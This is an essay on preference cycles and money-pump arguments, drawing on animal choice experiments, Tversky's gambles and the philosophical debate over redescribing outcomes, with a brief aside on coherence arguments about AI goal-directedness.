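In 2005 Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings to peck two keys for food. The birds used one key only when hungry and the other only after eating. The second key always delivered food after 10 seconds, while the delay on the first was 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. Then the researchers let the birds choose between the two keys.

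When both keys took 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the one they had encountered when hungry. They became indifferent only when that key took 17.5 seconds. How hungry they were when choosing did not affect their preference. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), an article based on material from the University of Oxford, reports that the starlings preferred a 15-second wait to a 10-second one even when they demonstrably knew how long each would take.

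The article is mainly about a similar experiment on locusts by Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer, published that year. The locusts encountered peppermint-flavored grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavored grass when less hungry, and later they behaved as if peppermint was better. When the researchers swapped the flavors, the preference reversed too.

These results are awkward for the one-level-deeper move. The starling waits five extra seconds for the same food it could get from a quicker key. If we say that it wants food soon, and define its utility function over food, delay and present hunger, we would expect it to choose the quicker key, so it fails the price test. We can't excuse it as we excused the man who had never noticed that walking made him hungry, because the starling knows about the quicker key.

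Yet the starling need not have a preference cycle. If it remembers one value for each key and always pecks the key with the higher value, its choices are transitive, and the remembered values serve as a utility function. Its problem is that it could get its food sooner. This is nearly the reverse of the diner's case, since he seems inconsistent until we find out what he is getting for his money. We have been assuming that people choose by what an exchange will give them, but a man who has preferred a mediocre restaurant ever since he arrived there starving may be choosing by what that first dinner gave him.

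The remembered value depends on more than hunger. *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2009) reports another experiment, which Kacelnik and colleagues summarize. Starlings learned about keys in two settings, one with delays of 5 and 10 seconds and the other with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. When the birds later chose between the two 10-second keys, they preferred the one that had been the better key in its setting. They still preferred a 5-second key to a 10-second key when each had been the better one. When the researchers lengthened the delays in the second setting to 14 and 28 seconds, the birds were indifferent between its 14-second key and the 10-second key from the first. So a researcher who had recorded every bird's hunger, past and present, would still have missed the effect of the other key in each setting.

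Kacelnik and colleagues think that remembering value in this way is probably useful in the wild, where a food that an animal usually finds when it is starving does it more good. They report consistent results in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. The article on locusts speculates that people may be similar. It mentions that Elvis Presley loved fried peanut butter sandwiches all his life after his mother made them for him when the family was poor, though he may just have liked the taste.

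### Next week's snack

Present hunger had no effect on the starlings' preference, but it affects people's preferences even when it shouldn't. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week. Some would receive it just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. The time of choosing varied too, with some workers choosing after lunch and others in the late afternoon.

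People chose different snacks for the following week depending on whether they expected to be hungry then, which makes sense. But their hunger when they chose also made a difference. Among people who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when they ate, 78% picked an unhealthy snack such as a chocolate bar. Among people who were not hungry and did not expect to be, 26% did. The other two groups fell in between. Whether or not people expected to be hungry the following week, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when they chose.

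We can use the voucher test on these workers. Suppose one of them is hungry on Monday afternoon and picks a chocolate bar for the following Tuesday. On Wednesday, after a good lunch, he pays a dollar to change it to an apple. By Thursday afternoon he is hungry again and pays another dollar to change it back. He now has the voucher he started with and $2 less, and he hasn't received a snack yet. Read and van Leeuwen compared different people and didn't offer them these trades, so we don't know how many workers would make both. But if present hunger changes a worker's choice about the same future snack, somebody could make money by selling him these changes.

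If we recorded his hunger each time he chose, his preferences would fit a utility function over snacks and present hunger, with no cycle. This wouldn't show that he was choosing well. What he will get out of the snack depends on how hungry he is on Tuesday, when he eats it, and not on how hungry he is on Thursday, when he chooses it. With ordinary meals we can ignore the difference, because people choose their food shortly before they eat it.

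When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again, and people chose unhealthy snacks far more often than they had in advance. They probably found the chocolate harder to refuse when it was in front of them, though they might instead have learned something about their appetite during the week.

### When an animal should choose in a cycle

In the examples so far, an animal that knew what it wanted and acted on it at a constant level of hunger would have chosen transitively. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that such an animal can do best by choosing in a cycle when the options in front of it affect what it expects to find later. In particular, an option it doesn't take today may insure it against a run of bad luck.

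An invented case shows how this can happen. A bird will choose between the same two foods today and tomorrow. There are three possible foods:

- berries, which supply 2 units;
- a beetle, which supplies 1 unit;
- a hunt, which supplies 8 units or nothing, with equal chances.

The bird starts with no food and dies unless it gets at least 2 units over the two days. Its fitness is 0 if it dies, and 40 plus the number of units it has eaten if it survives. The table shows its expected fitness for each first choice, assuming it makes the best choice available on the second day.

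| Foods on offer both days | Expected fitness by first choice | Best first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berries and beetle | Berries 44, beetle 43 | Berries |
| Beetle and hunt | Beetle 42, hunt 38 | Beetle |
| Hunt and berries | Hunt 47, berries 46 | Hunt |

This is a cycle, although the bird is equally hungry at each first choice and never makes a mistake. The berries make the hunt safe, because if the bird hunts today and catches nothing, it can eat berries tomorrow and live, with a fitness of 42. If it catches something, it can hunt again, and its expected fitness is 40 + 8 + 4 = 52, so the average is 47. When the other food is a beetle, a failed hunt leaves the bird needing 2 units tomorrow, and it has to hunt again with a 50% chance of dying, so it does better to eat one beetle each day.

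The cycle disappears if we also record what the bird expects tomorrow. If tomorrow's choice will be between berries and the hunt, the bird should rank today's options hunt, berries, beetle. If tomorrow's choice will be between the beetle and the hunt, it should rank them berries, beetle, hunt. Each ranking is transitive. We get a cycle only by taking one pair from the first ranking and another from the second, much as the researcher did with the stew, the bread and the sorbet.

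McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, extend the idea to an animal that is trying to gain food as fast as possible. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their result depends on the assumptions that the foods available now are a guide to what will be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. An animal that spends a long time on one food may miss a better one that appears in the meantime, or lose one that was there when it started. How much this matters depends on which foods are around, so an animal may do best to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The university points out that earlier work relied on changes in the animal's own state, and this result does not.

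Some readers thought the result was overstated. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis called it unsurprising, because the animal has more than three options once we count each option's chances of appearing and disappearing. A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, similarly observes that preferring A to B when you expect more B later doesn't commit you to always preferring A to B.

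Gintis is right about the theory, but a researcher in the field sees only an animal choosing between two foods. The behavioral ecologist Tanya Latty suggested to Nature News that animals rarely find two foods side by side, so they may have evolved to decide whether to eat the food in front of them or keep looking. An animal offered two foods at once may still be making that decision rather than comparing the two.

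### How often people choose in cycles

The best-known experiment on human preference cycles used gambles and had nothing to do with hunger. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before and was 1/24 more likely to win, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. A shaded sector on a disk showed the chance of winning.

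Tversky expected people comparing neighboring gambles to ignore the small difference in shaded area and choose the larger prize. Between the first gamble and the last, the difference in chances would be too large to ignore, so they would choose the better odds. Someone who chose this way would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but the last to the first. Most of the eight people he tested repeatedly showed such cycles. He had picked them from a group of 18 because they seemed inclined to choose that way in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not that they are common.

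Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. As the man with three levels of hunger showed, someone whose ranking varies can have a majority cycle even if every one of his rankings is transitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore used a different test. Write P(A, B) for the proportion of the time that a person chooses A over B. If he always chooses according to some transitive ranking, though not always the same one, then

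P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

Any single ranking of the three options can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. The average number of agreements over many rankings therefore can't exceed two either.

The man with three balanced levels of hunger scores 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, so he passes. The man with two levels and an uneven schedule scores 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 and fails, even though he never had a cyclic ranking. The test assumes the same mixture of rankings for every pair, which is reasonable only if the researcher offers the pairs in a jumbled order.

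Regenwetter and his coauthors re-examined earlier data and ran an experiment with 18 people. Nearly all of the results fitted preferences that vary but are always transitive. With only three options, this would be weak evidence, because two thirds of all possible combinations of the three choice proportions pass the test. The test is much stricter with five gambles, so the good fit there is stronger evidence.

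In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022) looked for cycles that random error can't explain, using how long people took to choose as well as what they chose. People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so timing can help separate preferences from mistakes. The paper concluded that, in two datasets, 19% and 14% of the cycles for which it could establish the underlying preferences were genuine rather than noise.

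Butler and Pogrebna also concluded that some people have intransitive preferences, according to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*. They used sets of gambles in which each one is more likely than not to pay more than the next, all the way round. For example, suppose that three gambles each pay one of three amounts with equal chances:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9;
- B pays $1, $6 or $8;
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

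A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of results, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. All three pay $5 on average. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and recording his hunger won't remove the cycle. If he wants money, he should be willing to pick one at random, and he shouldn't pay to swap one for another.

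Cycles seem to be less common in some other kinds of choice. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, allowed for errors in people's comparisons of health states and found no substantial or systematic departures from transitivity. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish had transitive preferences among three males, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

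Roundworms provide one of the clearest exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that particular doses of three odors reliably produced a cycle: the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The paper reports that the cycle did not come from pooling worms with different rankings. It traces the cycle to the way the odors affect one another inside single sensory neurons, which would make it a product of the worms' sense of smell, and nothing suggests that the worms get some deeper good out of it.

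### A state that fits may not be the cause

When someone's choices form a cycle, we can usually think of a hidden state that would explain them. The man in the first example might prefer sorbet because he is full, because it is late in the day, or because he has just eaten something salty. If he usually eats salty dinners in the evening, all three explanations fit his choices equally well. (The freedom to invent such states also raises a philosophical problem, since enough of them could excuse anything.)

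Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a case in which the same choice has two different explanations. You ask a political expert to bet on an election, hoping to learn who she thinks will win. She thinks one candidate will win, but she hates him so much that money would be worth nothing to her if he did. Her bets will therefore mislead you about her beliefs. Baccelli argues that we can't solve this problem with choices alone, and also need to know what people would prefer in situations they will never face. For the same reason, if the diner turned down the reset, we wouldn't know whether he had stopped wanting another dinner or had heard that the kitchen was closing.

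Regenwetter and his coauthors showed that varying transitive rankings could have produced the choices they studied, but they didn't observe anyone's ranking change or identify anything that would change it. The starling experiment comes closer to establishing a cause because the researchers changed the birds' food intake, but they offer two explanations for the effect. A well-fed bird has less to lose by choosing the poorer key, but it may also pay less attention, and the well-fed birds were slower to start pecking.

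To find out whether hunger explains the man's cycle, we would have to vary his hunger experimentally, as the researchers did with the starlings. We could give him a sandwich before a random half of the offers of each pair, whatever the time of day. If the sandwich moves sorbet from last place to first, hunger is at least part of the explanation. If he still prefers stew at noon and sorbet at nine, with or without the sandwich, we should investigate the time of day instead.

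## When redescription can excuse any choice

A researcher can check whether hunger explains a cycle, but many other excuses are easy to invent. If we accept them all, nobody has ever had a preference cycle, so we learn nothing about the diner when we deny that he has one.

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem with the case of Maurice, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains for his own sofa. (Turning them down for Rome strikes him as cultured.) So he prefers

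home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

His reasons make sense, and we may be reluctant to call him irrational. We can avoid doing so by splitting "home" into two outcomes:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

These preferences no longer form a cycle, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent them. Splitting one outcome into several by adding detail is called redescription, or reindividuation in most of the philosophical literature.

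*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example about politeness from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. Between a big apple and an orange, you take the apple. Between an orange and a small apple, you take the orange. Between the two apples, you take the small one, because leaving it for her would be rude. Here we split "big apple" into a big apple taken politely, which you like best, and a big apple taken rudely, which you like least.

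### A recipe that works on everyone

Maurice can cite cowardice and the guest can cite manners, but the method doesn't need a reason of this kind. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and we know nothing else about him. He can say that A when the alternative is B is one outcome, and A when the alternative is C is another. His preferences are then

A (instead of B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (instead of C),

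which is transitive.

The recipe works for any number of options. For every pair X and Y, it assigns "X when the alternative is Y" a utility of 1 if he picks X and 0 if he doesn't. Each of these outcomes occurs in only one choice, so the numbers can never conflict.

Ten options make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose one option from each pair. Only 10! of these patterns, about 3.6 million, follow from a strict ranking. Transitivity therefore normally excludes all but about one pattern in ten million. If we describe each outcome as including the alternative that was rejected, transitivity excludes none. Broome's worry that transitivity would become an empty requirement is known as the emptiness problem.

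Hungry and full make only one pair, so the diner needs a slightly different label, one that records what he had before. He can then say that being full after being hungry is one outcome and staying full is another. But the same label would excuse the man who paid $20 to exchange his "full" voucher for a "hungry" one and back again before dinner. He could say that the "full" voucher he ended up with was different from the one he started with, because he got it in exchange for a "hungry" one.

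*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses a similar recipe for people who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. It writes the whole set of available options into the utility function, and the resulting choices satisfy a standard consistency condition. But a preference between two options may still depend on which others are in the set, so the inconsistency between sets has only moved into the description.

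Filipović's investor Herb shows why this matters. Herb can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, while Fiat seems a fine idea when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. The recipe turns this into

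Fiat (instead of Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (instead of Volkswagen).

Herb now has transitive preferences, even though a Fiat share pays the same whatever else his broker mentioned. If these preferences count as transitive, it is hard to see which preferences could violate transitivity.

Broome used the problem against one view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. An extreme Humean believes that no combination of preferences is irrational either, but a moderate Humean believes that some are, and cyclic preferences are the obvious example. If redescription can remove every cycle, the moderate Humean loses her best example and has to find some limit on redescription.

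### Differences that it is rational to care about

Broome gives two versions of his own limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the second, we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way.

Herb fails both versions. The first has only one Fiat outcome, so his cycle remains. The second has two, and he must be indifferent between them because they pay the same. But by transitivity, his new ranking puts Fiat instead of Renault above Fiat instead of Volkswagen.

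Maurice passes Broome's test if he is right about cowardice. The test allows a difference to count when it changes how good the outcome is, and an evening at home may well be worse if it is cowardly. But a moderate Humean can't accept this test, because it requires her to say that some preferences are irrational by themselves. She would have to say that it is irrational for Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other, even if this preference fitted perfectly with everything else he wanted.

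Deciding which differences count is also hard. Filipović imagines that Maurice stops worrying about cowardice but expects to watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home. He would feel silly turning down real mountains to watch them on television. If feeling silly is enough to make staying at home a different outcome, Herb can ask why his hatred of certain pairings isn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. If it isn't enough, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him. We can't settle this by asking whether the preference is rational, because we were supposed to use the rule to decide that.

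José Luis Bermúdez sees a further difficulty, according to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If decision theory is about which outcomes are objectively better, it can judge choices a person has never faced, but the person can't use it to decide what to do.

In the diner's case, we need to distinguish hunger before dinner from hunger after it. The two differ by an enjoyable meal, which most people think is good. Seneca thought Roman banquets met no need and that wanting them was a vice. If he was right, the diner's second dinner may not count as a good, and Broome's rule might not let the diner treat the two kinds of hunger as different. It seems odd that a person's consistency should depend on whether Seneca was right about banquets.

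### Differences that matter to the chooser

A Humean will want the chooser to decide which differences count. Mamou argues that decision theory already works this way. A textbook description of a bet on the color of a ball lists only the money you could win, on the assumption that you don't also care about the color. If you do, the description is wrong and we need a new one. On Mamou's view, every description of a decision problem comes with the claim that it contains everything relevant to the chooser. Decision theory can then be used to work out what is consistent under that description, but not whether the description is correct.

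This stops Maurice from claiming that both descriptions are complete. He has a cycle if "home" captures everything he cares about in staying at home, but not if it leaves out cowardice.

The same point applies to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a program that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But they also prefer a program with a one-third chance that nobody will die to one in which 400 people will die. The programs are the same in both choices, so people seem to be contradicting themselves. Mamou replies that they are only if "saved" and "not dying" mean the same to them.

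Unfortunately, Herb stays within this limit. He does care whether Volkswagen was the alternative, so a complete description of his problem has to include it, and under that description his preferences are transitive. Mamou wants a separate theory to decide which descriptions are acceptable, but does not supply one. Filipović explains why the chooser's own interests can't settle this. Herb uses them both to rank the outcomes and to decide what counts as an outcome. If he puts Fiat in two places in his ranking, whatever reason he has for doing so also makes it two outcomes.

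It also doesn't help to average the two kinds of home, as Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory allows us to do. Give Maurice's four outcomes the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 again. If staying at home had an even chance of being cowardly, its value would be

½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5,

which lies between Rome and mountaineering. But Maurice knows what he is turning down. When the alternative is Rome, staying at home is worth 4, and when the alternative is mountaineering it is worth 1. His choices are the same as before.

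Philip Pettit, whose view Mamou summarizes, thinks we prefer things because of their properties. John wants to go to the cinema tonight because he likes films, but he is also reluctant to go because the same outing will disappoint his mother. Decision theory alone doesn't determine which properties make two outcomes different, so Pettit thinks it must rely on our everyday understanding of what moves people. By that standard Herb is unusual, since hardly anyone buys shares because of what else was on the list. But a Humean needs to know whether he is inconsistent. Mamou also finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported.

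James Dreier tries to catch people like Herb by asking about choices nobody could face. Maurice's new ranking puts home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so by transitivity he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never make this choice, because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is the alternative, but he can imagine it. His preferences are consistent if he would stay at home provided that nobody could call it cowardly. If he would go mountaineering anyway, cowardice was not the explanation. Dreier would also call Maurice irrational if he had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and did not care about the relation between the options.

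Mamou objects using the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But being in Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She doesn't prefer home to mountaineering under any description, so she fails the question we put to Maurice, though her reasons are as good as his.

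In her case we should have split Rome instead, and asked whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. She would. Mamou anticipates a repair like this and complains that she might have to examine every impossible comparison to prove that she is rational. This burden is limited if she can tell us what bothers her, because we then know which outcome to split.

Herb is harder for Dreier to handle. If we ask him to compare Fiat, as it seems to him beside Renault, with Volkswagen, he may well prefer Fiat, because Fiat bothers him only beside Volkswagen. He therefore passes the test, and Filipović sees no reason why other people with cyclic choices couldn't pass it in the same way.

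### Leaving the cycle in place

Filipović considers banning differences that consist only in what else was on offer. He has Herb reply that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Herb's reason for ranking Volkswagen above Fiat now appeals to something other than what else was on offer, but it is no better than his previous reason.

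Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting outcomes in this way. Staying at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down, and the cowardice belongs among his reasons for choosing. Maurice then has a real preference cycle. Since he also seems rational, Filipović infers that transitivity is required only in some domains.

He has a good argument against keeping both the redescription and the money pump. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for mountaineering. He pays to exchange it for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. A trader now offers him the mountaineering ticket. Staying at home would be cowardly once he has that offer, so he pays a third time. His redescribed preferences are transitive, but he has his original ticket back and has lost three payments.

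Broome thinks this trader cheats. The final offer turns home without cowardice into home with cowardice, which Broome compares to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has no secret knowledge and only makes offers that Maurice is free to refuse. Broome's comparison explains where the loss comes from, because the offer makes Maurice worse off before he replies. But the money pump still isn't a reason to have transitive preferences, since Maurice had them and lost his money anyway. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, makes the same point against Mamou, arguing that Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up the money pump as an effective argument for transitivity.

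If Maurice may keep his cycle, he still needs a way to choose. Filipović suggests that he could take the first trip he finds acceptable, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. He would then stop there instead of going around the cycle. Filipović also cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, who reviewed over 100 studies and found no evidence that people who violated the axioms of rationality had been money-pumped.

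Satisficing protects Maurice by having him ignore some of his preferences. If mountaineering is acceptable and comes up first, he chooses it, even though he prefers Rome and could have gone there. That may be sensible when comparing options takes effort, but it doesn't make his cycle any more reasonable.

We also lack a clear way to keep Herb out of the exempt domain. Filipović allows cycles for people who rank options by two or more characteristics, some of which matter only in certain comparisons. Herb's only objective is his return, so presumably transitivity still applies to him. But Herb could say that his dislike of certain pairings is a second characteristic, and we would again have to decide whether it counts. Filipović presents his proposal as a brief draft and leaves the boundaries of the domains to later work.

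### The diner's difference is in the past

The diner does better than Herb under these limits.

| Limit | Herb | The diner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broome's rule | Fails, because his shares pay the same either way | Passes if enjoying dinner is good |
| Dreier's impossible choices | Passes | Passes |
| Pettit's properties | Passes only if we accept "beside Volkswagen" as a property that moves people | Passes, because people often pay for pleasure |
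| Mamou's complete description | Passes | Passes |
| Filipović's undivided outcomes | Keeps his cycle, and is irrational unless his domain is exempt | Passes without an exemption |

The last row is consistent with Filipović's rejection of fine splitting, even though the diner seems to need it. Filipović objects to distinguishing outcomes by the rejected alternative, but not by their histories. He borrows Dreier's example that a stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100, whatever else was available. Hunger after a superb dinner differs from hunger before one in the same way, because the diner has had his dinner whether or not anybody then offers him a reset.

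This also protects him from Maurice's trader, because no offer made at nine o'clock can undo the pleasure he had at eight. He hardly needs Dreier's imaginary choices either, because the vouchers for whole evenings would let him make real ones.

But a difference in history is not enough by itself. The man with the vouchers could also appeal to history, because he really did hold a "hungry" voucher in between. Mamou would have to excuse him if he said that this mattered to him. To distinguish him from the diner, we need to know what each gets from the past events he mentions.

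### Any behavior maximizes something

The emptiness problem also came up in Tyre's thread, in connection with AI. If outcomes are whole trajectories (the researchers' word for histories), then for any behavior we can construct a utility function that it maximizes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. So if we know only that a capable agent, human or AI, is coherent, we can't predict that it will seek power, money, or anything else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that coherence alone is uninformative, and adds that stronger conclusions typically need further assumptions, such as limits on the utility function. The objection is still current, since *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines utility over trajectories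 when it introduces agents as utility maximizers.

A commenter replied that we should favor simple utility functions. The twitching creature's function amounts to a list of everything it does, while "win at chess" is short and lets us predict moves in positions we have never seen. The commenter expected simple goals to explain highly capable agents well, but was unsure what argument supported this and conceded that the usual coherence arguments did not. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that makes the idea exact by weighting each utility function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Calculating it would require searching all possible utility functions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a measure for cases where we already have a particular function in mind, such as one that rewards a mouse for reaching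 cheese. The measure is based on how well that function predicts what the agent does.

### What naming the good adds

Looking one level deeper is also a redescription, since it replaces "hungry" and "full" with amounts of pleasure and money. A determined person could abuse it, but the abuse is easier to catch.

We can fit both of the diner's purchases by giving a number to each state at each hour, but "hungry at nine with the kitchen closed" is a new outcome, and we couldn't give it a number until he chose. If we instead say that he wants the pleasure of eating, we predict before he chooses that he will refuse the reset, and he can prove us wrong by buying it.

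Having only one good also lets transitivity rule out patterns of choice again. In the example with ten options, the recipe allowed all 35 trillion patterns. If we know how much of the good each option supplies after subtracting its price, only one pattern remains, apart from ties. We seldom know the amounts exactly, but even a rough estimate rules out many patterns, provided that we don't make a new estimate for every choice.

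The price test adds another way to fail, and Broome's account of the moderate Humean suggests why she can accept the test. Besides consistency, she recognizes a rule about means and ends, which Broome traces to Hume. If you prefer the result of one action to that of another, and don't care about the actions in themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second action. A diner who wants only pleasure and money breaks this rule if he pays for the reset when he knows a walk would do as well for less. We don't have to tell him that his desires are bad. He can still escape by saying he dislikes walking, but then he must also pay to avoid walks on other occasions.

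Herb says he wants only a higher return. If so, his preferences require him to expect a higher return from Fiat than from Renault, from Renault than from Volkswagen, and from Volkswagen than from Fiat. No three returns can satisfy all of these conditions. Even if his theory about the war makes him expect less from Fiat than from Volkswagen, he can't consistently hold both of the other expectations. We can therefore reject his excuse by checking his preferences against the good he named, without deciding which feelings are rational.

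Suppose Herb now says he wants peace of mind, and that certain pairings disturb it. His broker could choose a share for him and never tell him what else was available. If the pairings are what upset him, he should welcome this, and it would cost him less than repeated exchanges. If he turns it down and keeps paying, he fails the price test. If he accepts and is content with whatever share he gets, he has odd tastes but no preference cycle, and a Humean has no complaint against him.

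The same method helps with Maurice's documentary. We can cancel the documentary instead of deciding whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish two evenings at home. If he is then happy to stay at home when someone offers him mountaineering, feeling silly did matter to him. If he still insists on the mountains, he has to name another reason, which we can test in the same way.

He could keep adding goods as long as we kept testing them. After cowardice and silliness, he might mention his reputation, then his sister's opinion, then the look of his boots by the door. Each addition gives him another number to adjust, and with enough of them he could fit all his past choices without predicting any future ones, as with the bare recipe. Adding company to the diner's reasons for eating out is different if it also explains why the diner rarely books a table for one.

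## When the underlying good changes

Herb failed our tests because we could hold him to the good he had named. We can hold the diner to pleasure in the same way, but only while he wants it. If he stopped caring about pleasure between seven o'clock and nine, he could fail our tests at nine without being inconsistent. We first need to separate this kind of change from a milder one, in which he wants the same thing all evening but gets less of it each time.

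### Three dinners and no more

Suppose the diner arrives after a heavy lunch, so he has to buy a $10 reset before each $20 dinner, and each round costs $30. The first dinner gives him $50 worth of pleasure. But he gets used to the menu, and each later dinner gives him only 80% as much as the one before.

| Round | Pleasure | Cost | Gain from this round | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
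| 1 | $50.00 | $30 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $40.00 | $30 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $32.00 | $30 | $2.00 | $32.00 |
| 4 | $25.60 | $30 | −$4.40 | $27.60 |

The diner should stop after three dinners. One utility function over histories describes his preferences for the whole evening, ranking three dinners first, then two, four, one and none. He could have written this ranking down before he left home, so he hasn't changed his mind about hunger when he buys three resets and refuses a fourth, though an observer might think he had.

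Stigler and Becker's stable tastes work in the same way. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls this idea the Unchanging Utility Solution. He imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday which to deliver on Friday, he should say chocolate, because he values the pleasure of eating equally on both days and only the flavor that provides it has changed. Similarly, $10 might be worth less than £10 on Monday and more by Friday. As a joke, his brother once made the mistake of judging future meals by his present tastes. He refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

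### The gourmet and the ascetic

In another case, a gourmet decides that caring so much about food is shallow and that an ascetic lives better. He pays $100 for a pill that instantly gives him an ascetic's tastes and opinions. But this particular ascetic thinks he has given up one of the best things in life, so he pays another $100 for a pill that makes him a gourmet again. His old tastes return, along with his low opinion of gourmets.

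A trader who sells both pills can take $200 a round from the man until his money runs out. Suppose the man takes all the pills before breakfast one morning, so that he never eats a fine meal or keeps a fast in between. Then he isn't paying for anything he enjoys along the way, unlike the diner, who had eaten a dinner.

Could some good that both selves want explain the trades? Suppose that both care only about money and a good G. Let g be the dollar value of the G he would get from living as a gourmet from now on, and let a be the value of the G he would get as an ascetic. His two purchases require:

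- a − g > 100;
- g − a > 100.

Adding these gives 0 > 200, so no amounts of G can satisfy them all, whether G is pleasure or closeness to God. The proof depends on the timing, because if he lived each life for a year between pills, he could gain some G in each, and we would have to count it as we counted the diner's dinners.

Even if both selves want to live in a way they approve of, neither pill gets him any closer to this, because he disapproves of the life he has whether he is a gourmet or an ascetic. Someone who wanted only his own approval would do better to buy a pill that made him content with the life he already had.

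He may be mistaken about the pills. If he expects to be a happy ascetic, he should learn otherwise after a round or two, and then he will stop paying. The hard case is a man who knows exactly what he will think after each pill and buys it anyway, because by his present standard the other life is better.

This man has no preference cycle at any one moment. Each of his two selves has a coherent utility function, but the two functions rank the options differently. He loses money because each purchase changes which self makes the next one.

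### Planning around a change of taste

The economist Peter Hammond studied this kind of problem in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). He and other economists distinguish naive planners from sophisticated ones. A naive planner always follows the plan that looks best at the moment and ignores the possibility that his tastes will change. A sophisticated planner predicts what he will want later and chooses the best plan he will actually carry out.

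A naive gourmet buys the pill. A sophisticated one realizes that once he is an ascetic he will buy the return pill, so he would spend $200 and end up a gourmet again. He therefore refuses the first pill unless he is sure that nobody will sell him the second. Foresight deters him from the first purchase, though it made no difference to the diner.

The sophisticated gourmet is still stuck with a life he thinks is worse. He might even pay to have the return pill destroyed. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) study preferences between whole decision problems and give conditions that identify someone who plans this way.

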